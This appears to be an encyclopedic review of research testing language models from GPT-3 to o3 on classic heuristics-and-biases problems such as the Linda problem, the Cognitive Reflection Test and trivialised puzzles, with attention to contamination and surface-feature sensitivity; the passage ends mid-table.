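# Testing large language models on classic heuristics and biases experiments

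## The classic experiments and the first tests on GPT-3, 2022–2023

The heuristics and biases programme is psychological research that attributes systematic errors of judgement to mental shortcuts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began it in the early 1970s. They wrote short problems with a known right answer, or pairs of problems that should get the same answer, and showed that people's errors lean in a predictable direction. Since 2022, researchers have given the same problems to large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. They want to know whether the models make the same errors, and whether they can learn anything from those errors about how a model arrives at an answer.

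The most famous item is the Linda problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Respondents are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description cannot be more probable. Yet 85% of respondents chose it when they saw only those two options (Futility Closet, *The Linda Problem*, 2011), an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to representativeness, meaning that people judge probability by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and she seems more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

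The cab problem tests base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when judging its probability from specific evidence. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and a court finds that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. If the witness saw 100 of the city's cabs under the same conditions, they would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. The probability that the cab was blue is therefore 12 / (12 + 17), or about 41%. Many people answer 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores how few cabs are blue.

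The bat-and-ball problem is one of three short math problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, although ten cents comes to mind immediately.

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel fixed to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because equivalent information is worded differently. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*,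 offered one group $1,000 plus a choice between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. Another group got $2,000 and chose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final sums are identical, but most people took the sure option in the first case and gambled in the second.

The Linda, cab and bat-and-ball problems have right answers, so a single reply can show an error. In anchoring and framing experiments, an estimate of 45% or a choice to gamble is not wrong in itself. The bias is a difference between two conditions that should produce the same answers, so a researcher needs answers from both to detect it.

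### Putting a vignette to a model

Psychologists call a short written scenario with a question a vignette. A researcher can give a vignette to a language model as a prompt and let the model continue the text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. At temperature 1 it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

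A language model's training data may contain a test problem, its answer and commentary on it, which is called contamination. Psychologists can ask volunteers whether they have seen a problem before, but outsiders usually cannot check a model's training data directly. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024), a review of how researchers use language models in cognitive science, lists this lack of visibility among the field's outstanding problems.

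### Twelve vignettes for GPT-3

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), posted in June 2022 and published the following February, set the pattern for this work. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics treated OpenAI's GPT-3 as a participant in a psychology experiment. They used Davinci, the most powerful of the four versions then available, and set the temperature to 0 for the vignettes.

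They gave GPT-3 twelve vignettes and scored each answer on whether it was correct and on whether a person might have given it, either because it was right or because it was a common human mistake. Where the original problem had only two options, they added a third that was neither correct nor tempting. In the Linda problem, they added the option that Linda belongs to the NRA, the American gun lobby.

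GPT-3 got six of the twelve right, and all six of its errors were ones that people make. It chose the feminist bank teller. It gave the tempting wrong answer to all three CRT items: ten cents for the ball, 100 minutes for 100 machines to make 100 widgets when five machines make five in five minutes, and 24 days for lily pads to cover half a lake when they double daily and fill it in 48. (The right answers are five cents, five minutes and 47 days.)

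GPT-3's other two errors were on less famous problems. In one, the question is which of two hospitals, with about 15 and about 45 births a day, records more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys. Small samples vary more, so the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger about 25. GPT-3, like most people, answered that the numbers would be about the same. In the other problem, the choice is between two medical tests for telling a likely disease from an unlikely one. GPT-3 picked the test that usually comes out positive for the likely disease, as people usually do. The other test is slightly better, because a doctor who used it would reach the right diagnosis 90% of the time instead of 88%.

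On the cab problem, GPT-3 answered 0.4, close to the correct 0.41 and far from the usual human answer. It also solved Wason's card selection task, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. Only A and 7 can break the rule, A if it has an odd number on its back and 7 if it has a vowel. GPT-3 chose those two cards, whereas most people choose A and 4. Its other correct answers were on three simple problems about causes and one about choosing an informative question.

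Binz and Schulz then changed some of the vignettes slightly.

- They kept the cab problem's text but asked for the probability that the cab was black. All the cabs in the story are green or blue. GPT-3 answered 0.2, which happens to be the witness's error rate.
- They listed Wason's cards as 4, 7, A and K. GPT-3 now chose A and K, which is neither the right answer nor the usual human mistake.
- They wrote that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat. The sentence is now nonsense and nobody can work out a price for the ball, but GPT-3 still answered ten cents.
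- They recast a causal problem about deadly pills as one about objects that set off a sound box. GPT-3 said that a green object alone would make the box sound and, in answer to the very next question, that it would not. That next question had wrongly presupposed that the box stays silent, so GPT-3 may simply have gone along with it.

In their 2022 preprint, Binz and Schulz asked whether GPT-3 could pass as a human in a psychology experiment, and on the vignettes alone they answered no. The altered items partly support that answer. Binz and Schulz designed these versions to confuse the model and reported four of them, so the results show that small changes could make GPT-3 fail, but not how often they did. They also called the new mistakes unlike human ones without testing the altered versions on people. That claim seems safe enough for the black cab question but doubtful for the bat question,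 because a hurried reader could easily overlook the second "bat" or take it for a misprint, and answer ten cents too.

### Choices between gambles

Binz and Schulz worried that GPT-3 had already seen the vignettes in training, so they turned to experiments in which a program generates the text of each trial. The largest experiment used over 13,000 choices between two gambles from an existing collection. They measured regret, the gap in expected winnings between the best option and the one chosen. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, did better than chance and somewhat worse than people, while the three smaller versions did no better than chance. They also tried twelve wordings of the prompt on a sample of 2,500 gambles, and ten gave the same pattern.

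To look for biases they went back to the problems of the 1979 paper. Here they set the temperature to 1 and recorded the probability p that GPT-3 gave to one of the two options. For each pair of problems they compared the two probabilities by their log-odds ratio:

ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

Zero means that GPT-3 chose the same way in both problems. The problems in each pair are ordered so that a positive number means a shift in the same direction as people's choices. Unlike a single answer at temperature 0, this measure detects a tendency too weak to change the model's most likely option.

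By this test, GPT-3 showed three of six biases. It showed a framing effect, a certainty effect (a preference for guaranteed outcomes even at a slightly lower expected value), and an overweighting bias (treating a difference between two small probabilities, such as 1% and 2%, as more important than the same difference between large ones). It did not show an isolation effect, the human habit of ignoring a stage that all the options share, or the human tendency to treat the step from $10 to $20 as bigger than the step from $110 to $120.

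The sixth was the reflection effect. In *Prospect Theory*, people avoid risk when a sure gain is on offer and seek it when the alternative is a sure loss. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 lacked the effect, though the one-line definition in their published paper mistakenly reverses it, saying that people seek risk for gains and avoid it for losses.

The preprint's appendix lists GPT-3's choice probabilities, which are less clear-cut than a count of three in six. The table gives five of the pairs, with log-odds ratios calculated from these probabilities.

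| Effect | First problem | Second problem | Probability of the riskier option | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | After a gift of $1,000: 50% chance of $1,000 more, or a sure $500 more | After a gift of $2,000: 50% chance of losing $1,000, or a sure loss of $500 | 0.52, then 0.62 | +0.41 |
| Certainty | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% of $2,400 and 1% of nothing, or a sure $2,400 | 33% chance of $2,500, or 34% chance of $2,400 | 0.20, then 0.39 | +0.89 |
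| Certainty | 80% chance of $4,000, or a sure $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000, or 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.28, then 0.22 | −0.30 |
| Reflection | 80% chance of $4,000, or a sure $3,000 | 80% chance of losing $4,000, or a sure loss of $3,000 | 0.28, then 0.69 | +1.75 |
| Isolation | 25% chance of reaching a second stage, then 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000, or 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.67, then 0.22 | −1.94 |

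GPT-3 showed a small framing effect. People switch from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changes, whereas GPT-3 leaned slightly towards the gamble under both wordings and a little more under the second. Its answers matched the human pattern on one of the certainty pairs and went against it on the other. On the reflection pair in the table, GPT-3 showed exactly the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky described, but its results on pairs with other probabilities were inconsistent with that result and with one another. On the isolation pair, GPT-3 responded to the two-stage structure, but in the opposite direction from people.

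Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people overweight low probabilities, and that this may help explain the appeal of both gambling and insurance. GPT-3 usually chose neither the gamble nor the insurance. Offered a 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, it chose the gamble with a probability of only 0.10. Given a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 or a sure loss of $5, it chose the sure loss with a probability of only 0.17. These results seem at odds with the finding that GPT-3 had an overweighting bias, but they do not strictly conflict with it, because the study defines that bias in terms of differences between probabilities.

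Contamination also complicates these contrasts. Binz and Schulz argued that program-generated tasks cannot have been in the training data. That may be true of most of the 13,000 gambles, but the bias tests reuse problems from one of the most cited papers in economics, often with the original sums of money, so they are about as exposed to contamination as the Linda problem.

The study's remaining experiments are less closely related to the heuristics and biases programme. GPT-3 earned more than people on a bandit task, in which a player learns the payoffs of two options by trying them. Its choices in a two-step game were consistent with those of a player who plans using a model of the game. In a causal task, it made the same predictions whether one substance caused the other two or the three formed a chain, which suggests that it did not use the causal information at all.

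*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) also found mixed results. It tested GPT-3 for five effects and found four of them. These were priming and three effects that concern numbers, including the distance effect, in which people find it easier to compare two numbers the further apart they are. GPT-3 did not show anchoring, the only one of the five from Tversky and Kahneman's programme, though later studies with other models and finer measures complicated that result.

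### What twelve answers can support

Some of the agreement between GPT-3's errors and human errors comes from the scoring. In the Linda, hospital and medical-test problems, two of the three options counted as human-like, so a model choosing at random would give a human-like answer to each problem two times in three. The CRT items are stricter because the model can answer with any number. GPT-3 gave the specific wrong answer that people tend to give on all three, which chance does not explain.

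GPT-3's human-like answers might come from memory. Accounts of the Linda problem nearly always mention which option most people choose, and discussions of the bat and ball problem give the common wrong answer, ten cents, alongside the correct five. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) took up this point in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*, a letter to the journal that had published Binz and Schulz's study. Binz and Schulz had themselves conceded it. The model might process these problems much as people do, or it could be repeating what people have written. Its correct answers are no better evidence of reasoning than its human-like mistakes, because textbooks also give the solutions, such as 41% for the cab problem and A and 7 for the card problem.

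The Wason prompt printed in the preprint's appendix is inconsistent. It describes each card as having a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, a leftover from a different version of the task, but then shows two cards with letters and asks about vowels. GPT-3 gave the textbook answer anyway, but not when the cards came in an unfamiliar order. This is consistent with recall, as is its unchanged answer of ten cents to the nonsensical bat-and-ball problem. Neither result proves that GPT-3 had memorised the items, but anyone who credits it with the logic of the card task has to explain why its answer depended on the order of the cards.

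Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) were more sympathetic to the project in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary in the same journal. They noted that standard benchmarks often let a system be right for the wrong reasons, and that experiments designed to expose how people think might do better. They also pointed out that people's answers depend on context too, though perhaps not in the same ways. But they thought it unlikely that GPT-3 used the explicit strategies some people use on the card task, such as trying out different choices to see what each would reveal, because people do this in working memory and GPT-3 has none. They regretted that the study could not explain why GPT-3 succeeded and failed where it did, and added that psychologists have been trying to explain the same thing about humans for over a century and still have a long way to go.

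Sample size also limits the comparison with people. The human result on the Linda problem is a proportion, and it varies with the conditions. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found that significantly fewer people commit the fallacy when they have a mild incentive to answer correctly. GPT-3's result is one answer at temperature 0. That answer doesn't show whether the model gave the feminist option a probability of 0.99 or only slightly more than the other options, which would be very different findings. Binz and Schulz wondered whether to treat GPT-3 as one participant or many, since it is a single model that learned to imitate the writing of many people. Running the twelve prompts again would have returned the same twelve answers, so firmer conclusions required many new items, which other researchers were soon writing for GPT-3's successors.

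## ChatGPT and GPT-4 stop giving the intuitive wrong answer, 2023

The three original CRT problems are a small sample and were probably in the models' training data. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) therefore prepared 150 new CRT items and 50 semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption that readers tend to miss. They gave all 200 items to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, at temperature 0. They also recruited 500 people online and gave each of them four items, one of each kind. They excluded 45 people who said they had used a language model or another outside source, which left 455.

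The new CRT items keep the structure of the three original problems and change the story and the numbers.

| Type | Example | Working | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together. The potato costs $1 more than the camera. How much is the camera? | x + (x + 1) = 1.40, so x = 0.40 / 2 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machine | Seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours. How long do four people take to tailor four? | Each person makes one jacket in seven hours, however many work side by side | 7 hours | 4 hours |
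| Doubling | A colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. When is the cave half full? | 2ᵗ = 2⁶⁰ / 2 = 2⁵⁹ | 59 days | 30 days |

In the price items, the words "more than" invite the reader to subtract one figure from the other and stop there. The machine items set up a pattern (seven, seven, seven) that readers are tempted to complete with four, four, four. The doubling items tempt readers to treat growth as steady and halve the time. Hagendorff and colleagues scored each answer as correct, intuitive (the tempting wrong answer) or atypical (any other wrong answer).

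### The rise and fall of the tempting answer

The smallest models mostly gave atypical answers. GPT-1 answered the bat question with "a lot", and babbage, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, said the cave would be half full after about 10 days. Babbage and the somewhat larger curie got 15% of the CRT items right, but only one of those correct answers was not to a machine item, where a model can succeed by repeating the most frequent number in the question.

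Intuitive wrong answers became more common as the models grew, from 21% of curie's answers to between 70% and 90% of those from the three versions of davinci. The ChatGPT models largely stopped giving them.

| | CRT: correct | CRT: intuitive | Semantic illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

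Davinci-003 gave the intuitive wrong answer more often than people did. A later version of the study's preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), gives the results by type, and davinci-003 gave that answer on all 50 price items. ChatGPT-3.5 solved all the price items, but only 56% of the doubling items and fewer than a quarter of the machine items. All of its intuitive errors were on the machine items.

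The semantic illusions test whether the pattern depends on arithmetic. One asks which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família, located in Madrid. The tempting answer is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. A model can't notice the mistake if it doesn't know where the church is, so after each tempting answer the researchers reset the model and asked it for the relevant fact. If it failed, they counted the original answer as atypical. Davinci-003 still gave the tempting answer to 72% of the illusions, and people gave it to 64%. The researchers describe this check only for the models, so some people may not have known the facts.

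### Three experiments on the cause

Hagendorff and colleagues interpreted these results through dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. A language model computes each token in a single pass through its network, which they compared to System 1. But each pass takes in everything the model has written so far, so the model can use written intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, much as a person uses a notepad. Davinci-003 answered in a few words, whereas 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's CRT answers and 85% of ChatGPT-4's included some written reasoning.

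To test whether the reasoning made the difference, the researchers first added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to davinci-003's prompts. The model then wrote out steps every time. Intuitive answers fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%. Much of the algebra was bad, so atypical answers rose from 15% to 43%.

The prompt also suggested a method by mentioning algebra. In a preprint with an earlier set of items, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tried the vaguer "Let's think step by step" on the same model. Only 18% of its CRT answers were correct, and 71% were still intuitive. The items differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that mentioning algebra helped, in addition to having the model write out its reasoning.

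Next, the researchers told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer and not to explain it. ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95% correct to 88%, while its intuitive answers rose from 0% to 10%. (The researchers report a baseline of 95% for this experiment but 96% in the main results.) ChatGPT-3.5's overall score did not change significantly, but it dropped from 100% to 80% on the price items and rose from 56% to 88% on the doubling items.

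In the last experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues showed davinci-003 solved examples of the same type before each question. Two examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92% on the machine items, and seven raised it from 12% to 92% on the doubling items. The price items were harder, and 30 examples raised its accuracy from 0% to 78%. They compared this to a person developing good intuitions through practice, and suggested that the ChatGPT models already had such intuitions. But a model can also learn shortcuts from the examples. It can solve every doubling item by subtracting one from the total time, and every machine item by repeating the duration in the question, without representing growth or rates of work. A correct one-line answer from ChatGPT-4 could come from a similar shortcut.

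Hagendorff and Fabi's preprint also reports a test without the misleading wording. They changed "The food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker" to "The food processor costs $40", kept the number of workers the same in the machine items, and deleted the sentence about doubling. Davinci-003 then got 100% of the price items right, 86% of the machine items and 98% of the doubling items. This shows that it could do the sums. It is weaker evidence that the removed words had caused the errors, because in each of their examples the right answer to the simplified question is the tempting wrong answer to the original. If the two appliances cost $200 together, the rice cooker costs $160 in the simplified version, which is also the answer davinci-003 had given to the original. A model that ignored "more than the rice cooker" would answer $160 both times.

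### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the change, since OpenAI published little about how it trained these models. They thought model size was an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI had made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning davinci-003 for chat, and the two were probably about the same size. Chain of thought explains at most part of the change, because ChatGPT-4 did so well without it.

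Another possible explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI had already used it on earlier davinci models, and davinci-003 still gave the tempting answer 80% of the time, so human feedback alone did not remove the error. ChatGPT's version of the procedure was more elaborate and included conversations in which trainers wrote both sides, which could have helped with the semantic illusions in particular. Hagendorff and Fabi point out that people rarely answer a question by challenging it, so a model trained only on ordinary text would have seen few examples of that response.

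The remaining possible explanation is exposure to similar problems. In the June 2023 preprint, Hagendorff and Fabi called it unlikely that OpenAI had fine-tuned the models on CRT items and semantic illusions. In the version published by October, they thought it likely that the ChatGPT models had been trained on enough CRT-like tasks to answer them intuitively, and conceded that some models might have solved the more schematic items from memory. The items support this. One asks about a boat and a potato that cost $110 together, where the boat costs $100 more, which is the bat-and-ball problem with the prices multiplied by 100. New wording helps rule out memorised sentences, but does much less to rule out a learned template. The illusions have no common template, so exposure explains ChatGPT-4's 88% on them less well.

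The prompts also changed between generations. The older models received each item between the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", which encourages short replies, while the ChatGPT models received it as a chat message with a standard instruction to be helpful. The change may explain some of the difference in style, but it doesn't explain ChatGPT-4's good results when it had to answer briefly.

Later work on open models makes it harder to explain the right answers simply by practice. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of the OLMo3 models from different points in pretraining, before any training on instructions or human feedback. They made 200 variants of each CRT problem and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the correct and the tempting answer, so the model could not write out its reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter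 model switched back and forth between the two answers during training, while the 7-billion-parameter model mostly stayed with the tempting answer on the bat-and-ball and lily-pad problems. A model can therefore come to prefer the right answer without human feedback or a chain of thought, and can lose that preference with more training. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the most recent training data may affect which one the model uses.

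Researchers apply dual-process theory to models loosely. Wen and colleagues label the correct answer System 2 thinking, although the model writes nothing before it. Hagendorff and colleagues would call the same answer a well-developed System 1. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) instead applies the terms to a model's reasoning setting, likening reasoning switched off to System 1 and high effort to System 2. It cites earlier findings that reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long chain of thought before answering, seem less prone to some quick errors. The CRT can add little to that comparison because ChatGPT-4 scored 96%, leaving later models almost no room to improve. The labels are convenient shorthand for whether a model writes out its steps, but they do not explain why ChatGPT-4 usually answers correctly without writing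 any.

### Whether a trick question deserves a correction

Psychologists who study ecological rationality object to the idea of an intuitive "error". They hold that a way of deciding should be judged by how well it suits the environment in which people use it, and that the CRT and the semantic illusions are artificial environments built to mislead. Hagendorff and colleagues took up this objection and asked whether a model should overlook small mistakes in a question, as people tend to. The fuller case for doing so, given in their preprints, is that conversation depends on quick turns and would break down if each speaker checked every word of the other's. They weighed this against the harm that models do when they repeat or invent falsehoods, but did not take a side.

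The objection is weak for the CRT, since anyone who asks what the camera costs presumably wants the real price. It matters more for the illusions, where a person who answers "two" to the question about Moses and the Ark has understood what the speaker meant. But a model can correct a question and still answer it. ChatGPT-4 replied that the Sagrada Família is in Barcelona, not Madrid, and that Gaudí designed it, so the questioner got the answer they wanted with only one extra clause to read.

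### How much disappeared

The published paper's title includes the claim that the biases "disappeared in ChatGPT". The experiments support this for ChatGPT-4 on CRT items and nearly support it on semantic illusions, but ChatGPT-3.5 still gave the intuitive wrong answer to 44% of the machine items. All ten models came from OpenAI, which the researchers listed as a limitation. Hagendorff and Fabi had tried a few others and found that intuitive answers rose there too, with 56% from BLOOM and 63% from a small LLaMA model across the CRT and the illusions. They had no later versions of those models to test whether intuitive answers then fell.

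Other biases were still present in GPT-4. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested for the certainty effect, the decoy effect (an option becomes more popular once a clearly worse version of it joins the list) and belief bias (the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable). Their bias score is the share of answers that pick a target option when the biasing element is present, minus the share when it is absent, so 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

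The original davinci scored 0.00 for the certainty effect, davinci-002 scored 0.24 and davinci-003 scored 0.67. Mistral, a French company's open model, went from 0.03 to 0.29 after training on instructions. In a slightly different format with one sample question, GPT-4 scored 0.20 for the certainty effect and davinci-003 scored 0.43. But for a decoy that favoured the more expensive product, GPT-4 scored 0.38 and davinci-003 scored 0.00.

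A low bias score does not always mean good judgement. In the decoy experiments, the original davinci nearly always chose whichever option came last, regardless of content, so it could not show a human bias. Similarly, the smallest models avoided the intuitive wrong answer on the CRT because they had not understood the question. Some of the increase in bias after instruction training may therefore have occurred because models had begun to follow the task.

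The same group later looked for the source of the biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias profiles than models with the same instruction data. If this also holds for OpenAI's much larger models, chat training could have suppressed the tempting answers to CRT items and left other biases from pretraining in place.

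Models that avoid the intuitive wrong answer can still make other mistakes. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve tasks, including the Linda, hospital and Wason problems but not the CRT, and ran each task ten times. At the default temperature, the same model often got a problem right in one run and wrong in another. GPT-4 did best, with about 81% correct, though some of those answers included faulty reasoning. The reported proportions imply that only 5 of GPT-4's 23 wrong answers were the usual human mistake, compared with 26 of 79 for GPT-3.5. Rewording the problems in ways that make them easier for people mostly did not help the models. Many of the errors came from bad arithmetic and inconsistent logic, which a test that looks only for human biases would miss.

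*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compared models from three companies with 169 people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models, tested in August 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task put Wason's card problem at an airport, where an agent must check that everyone flying abroad shows a passport. Claude and Gemini got over 90% right in every language. GPT-4o got about 85% in English and 88% in Hebrew but only 45% in Russian, slightly below the Russian-speaking participants' 49%.

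Another task, from Tversky and Kahneman, is to judge whether the letter R is more common at the start of a word or in third place. Third place is correct, but people tend to say the start because words that start with R come to mind more easily. In English, Gemini got 95% right, Claude 72%, GPT-4o 59% and people 24%. In Russian, GPT-4o got 94% right, Gemini 70% and Claude 43%.

The models did worst when asked in English whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. GPT-4o gave the official answer, "no", in 2 of 58 attempts. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the official answer comes from a count of news text, where "no" also appears in phrases like "no evidence". Someone who thinks only of replies to questions could reasonably choose "yes". The results for the letter R and the airport are harder to dismiss. Changing the language while keeping the logic the same could lower a model's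 accuracy by around 40 percentage points.

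## Separating reasoning from memory of the Linda problem, 2024–2026

Contamination can produce either answer to the Linda problem, because published accounts of the problem usually give both the common error and the correction. GPT-3 may have copied the error when it chose the feminist bank teller, and a later model that chooses the bank teller may be copying the correction, including its explanation of the conjunction rule.

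Researchers have mainly changed the problem in four ways to get around this.

| Change | Example | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Linda becomes Bob | Recall triggered by the name | Recall triggered by the rest of the text |
| Newly written item | A birdwatcher who may drive a truck | Recall of the wording | A learned shortcut, such as choosing the shorter option |
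| Generated items | A program fills in a template hundreds of times | Recall of the wording, and luck on a few items | The same shortcut, and faults in items that nobody checked |
| Trivialised item | The text states that Linda is a feminist | Success by copying the textbook answer | Whether a failure comes from memory or from careless reading |

In a conjunction problem with two options, the shorter one is nearly always right, so a model could solve any number of new items by picking it, without considering probability. The 200 items that Hagendorff and colleagues wrote to avoid contamination had a similar weakness. A student who learns the conjunction rule from a textbook and applies it to a new person has reasoned, but it is hard to tell whether a model is applying the rule or just picking the shorter option.

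### Changing the words and keeping the logic

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested nine models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They say that a model has a token bias if changing words that don't affect the logic shifts its answers in a predictable direction. To measure this they gave each model matched pairs of problems, an original and a changed version, and looked only at the pairs where the model got one right and the other wrong. If n₁₂ is the number of pairs in which it solved only the original, and n₂₁ the number in which it solved only the changed version, the McNemar statistic is

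z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of problems, each with an original and a changed version. It gets both versions right in 60 pairs, both wrong in 15, only the original right in 20, and only the changed version right in 5. Its accuracy falls from 80% on the originals to 65% on the changed versions, and z = (5 − 20) / √25 = −3. If the change made no difference, the 25 pairs with one right answer should split about evenly, and z would be −3 or lower only about once in 490 tries.

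In their best-known test, Jiang and colleagues gave the model 500 generated problems, each preceded by a worked example that was either the Linda problem or one about a man called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems after the Linda example but not after the Bob example, and the reverse was true for 13, so its accuracy was 19 percentage points lower with the Bob example (z = −8.7). Mistral Large's accuracy was 54 points lower. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall significantly when it answered directly, but it fell by about 8 points when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Llama 2 70B showed the same pattern.

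Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall to the name "Linda", but they changed much more than the name. The replacement example describes Bob, a 29-year-old environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, and lists the longer option first. The Linda example lists the shorter, correct option first, and so do four of the five kinds of test problem as the paper's appendix describes them. A model that copied the position of the sample answer would therefore do worse after the Bob example, regardless of the character's name. The experiment shows that most of these models relied on surface features of the example, but not which ones.

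Another test used 400 pairs of problems, with the misleading detail in the original replaced by an irrelevant one in the changed version. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage. The original options are that he works in law enforcement, or that he works in law enforcement and takes part in cultural preservation organisations. The changed version replaces the cultural preservation work with learning to play the ukulele. Almost every model did better on the changed versions. With no worked examples, GPT-4o solved 360 of the 400 problems only in the changed version and 5 only in the original. With three worked examples, it solved nearly all the problems in both versions.

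Jiang and colleagues count this gain as evidence against genuine reasoning. But representativeness also predicts it in people, who have no reason to prefer the longer option when the added detail doesn't suit Kai. The result is therefore better evidence of a human-like bias than of memory. GPT-4o showed that bias on generated problems a year after ChatGPT-4 had nearly perfect scores on the CRT. Celebrity names had a weaker effect. When the researchers replaced a name such as Taylor Swift with an ordinary one in 100 problems, accuracy rose significantly in 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt.

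Other researchers rewrote the Linda problem itself. Suri and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to imagine a woman with long hair and a colourful coat, reading in the corner of a café, and to say whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) reports that people did better than GPT-3.5 on this item. Chadimová and colleagues then replaced its loaded words with meaningless strings, so that the options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i". GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 and Microsoft's Copilot were given both versions, and they committed the conjunction fallacy less often with the strings. This suggests that the meaning of the words had caused many of the errors. The result is weaker evidence about whether the models could apply the conjunction rule, because the strings also make it obvious that one option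 is the other with something added.

### Making the puzzles trivial

A model that has memorised the correction should fail on a version of the problem in which the correction is wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 famous puzzles and edited each one as little as possible to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some algebra. The trivialised version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

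The trivialised Linda text adds the sentence "She is active in the feminist movement." The options are that Linda is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement, so the text already states the answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 recognised the Linda problem, recited the original options and explained the conjunction rule. It added that "the correct answer is always option A" and concluded that Linda was more probably a bank teller. Its mistake was to repeat the well-known correction to the original problem, on which GPT-3 had committed the conjunction fallacy.

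Malek and colleagues also reworded 64 of the trivialised puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | 97 famous puzzles | 97 trivialised versions | 64 trivialised versions | The same 64, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
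| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

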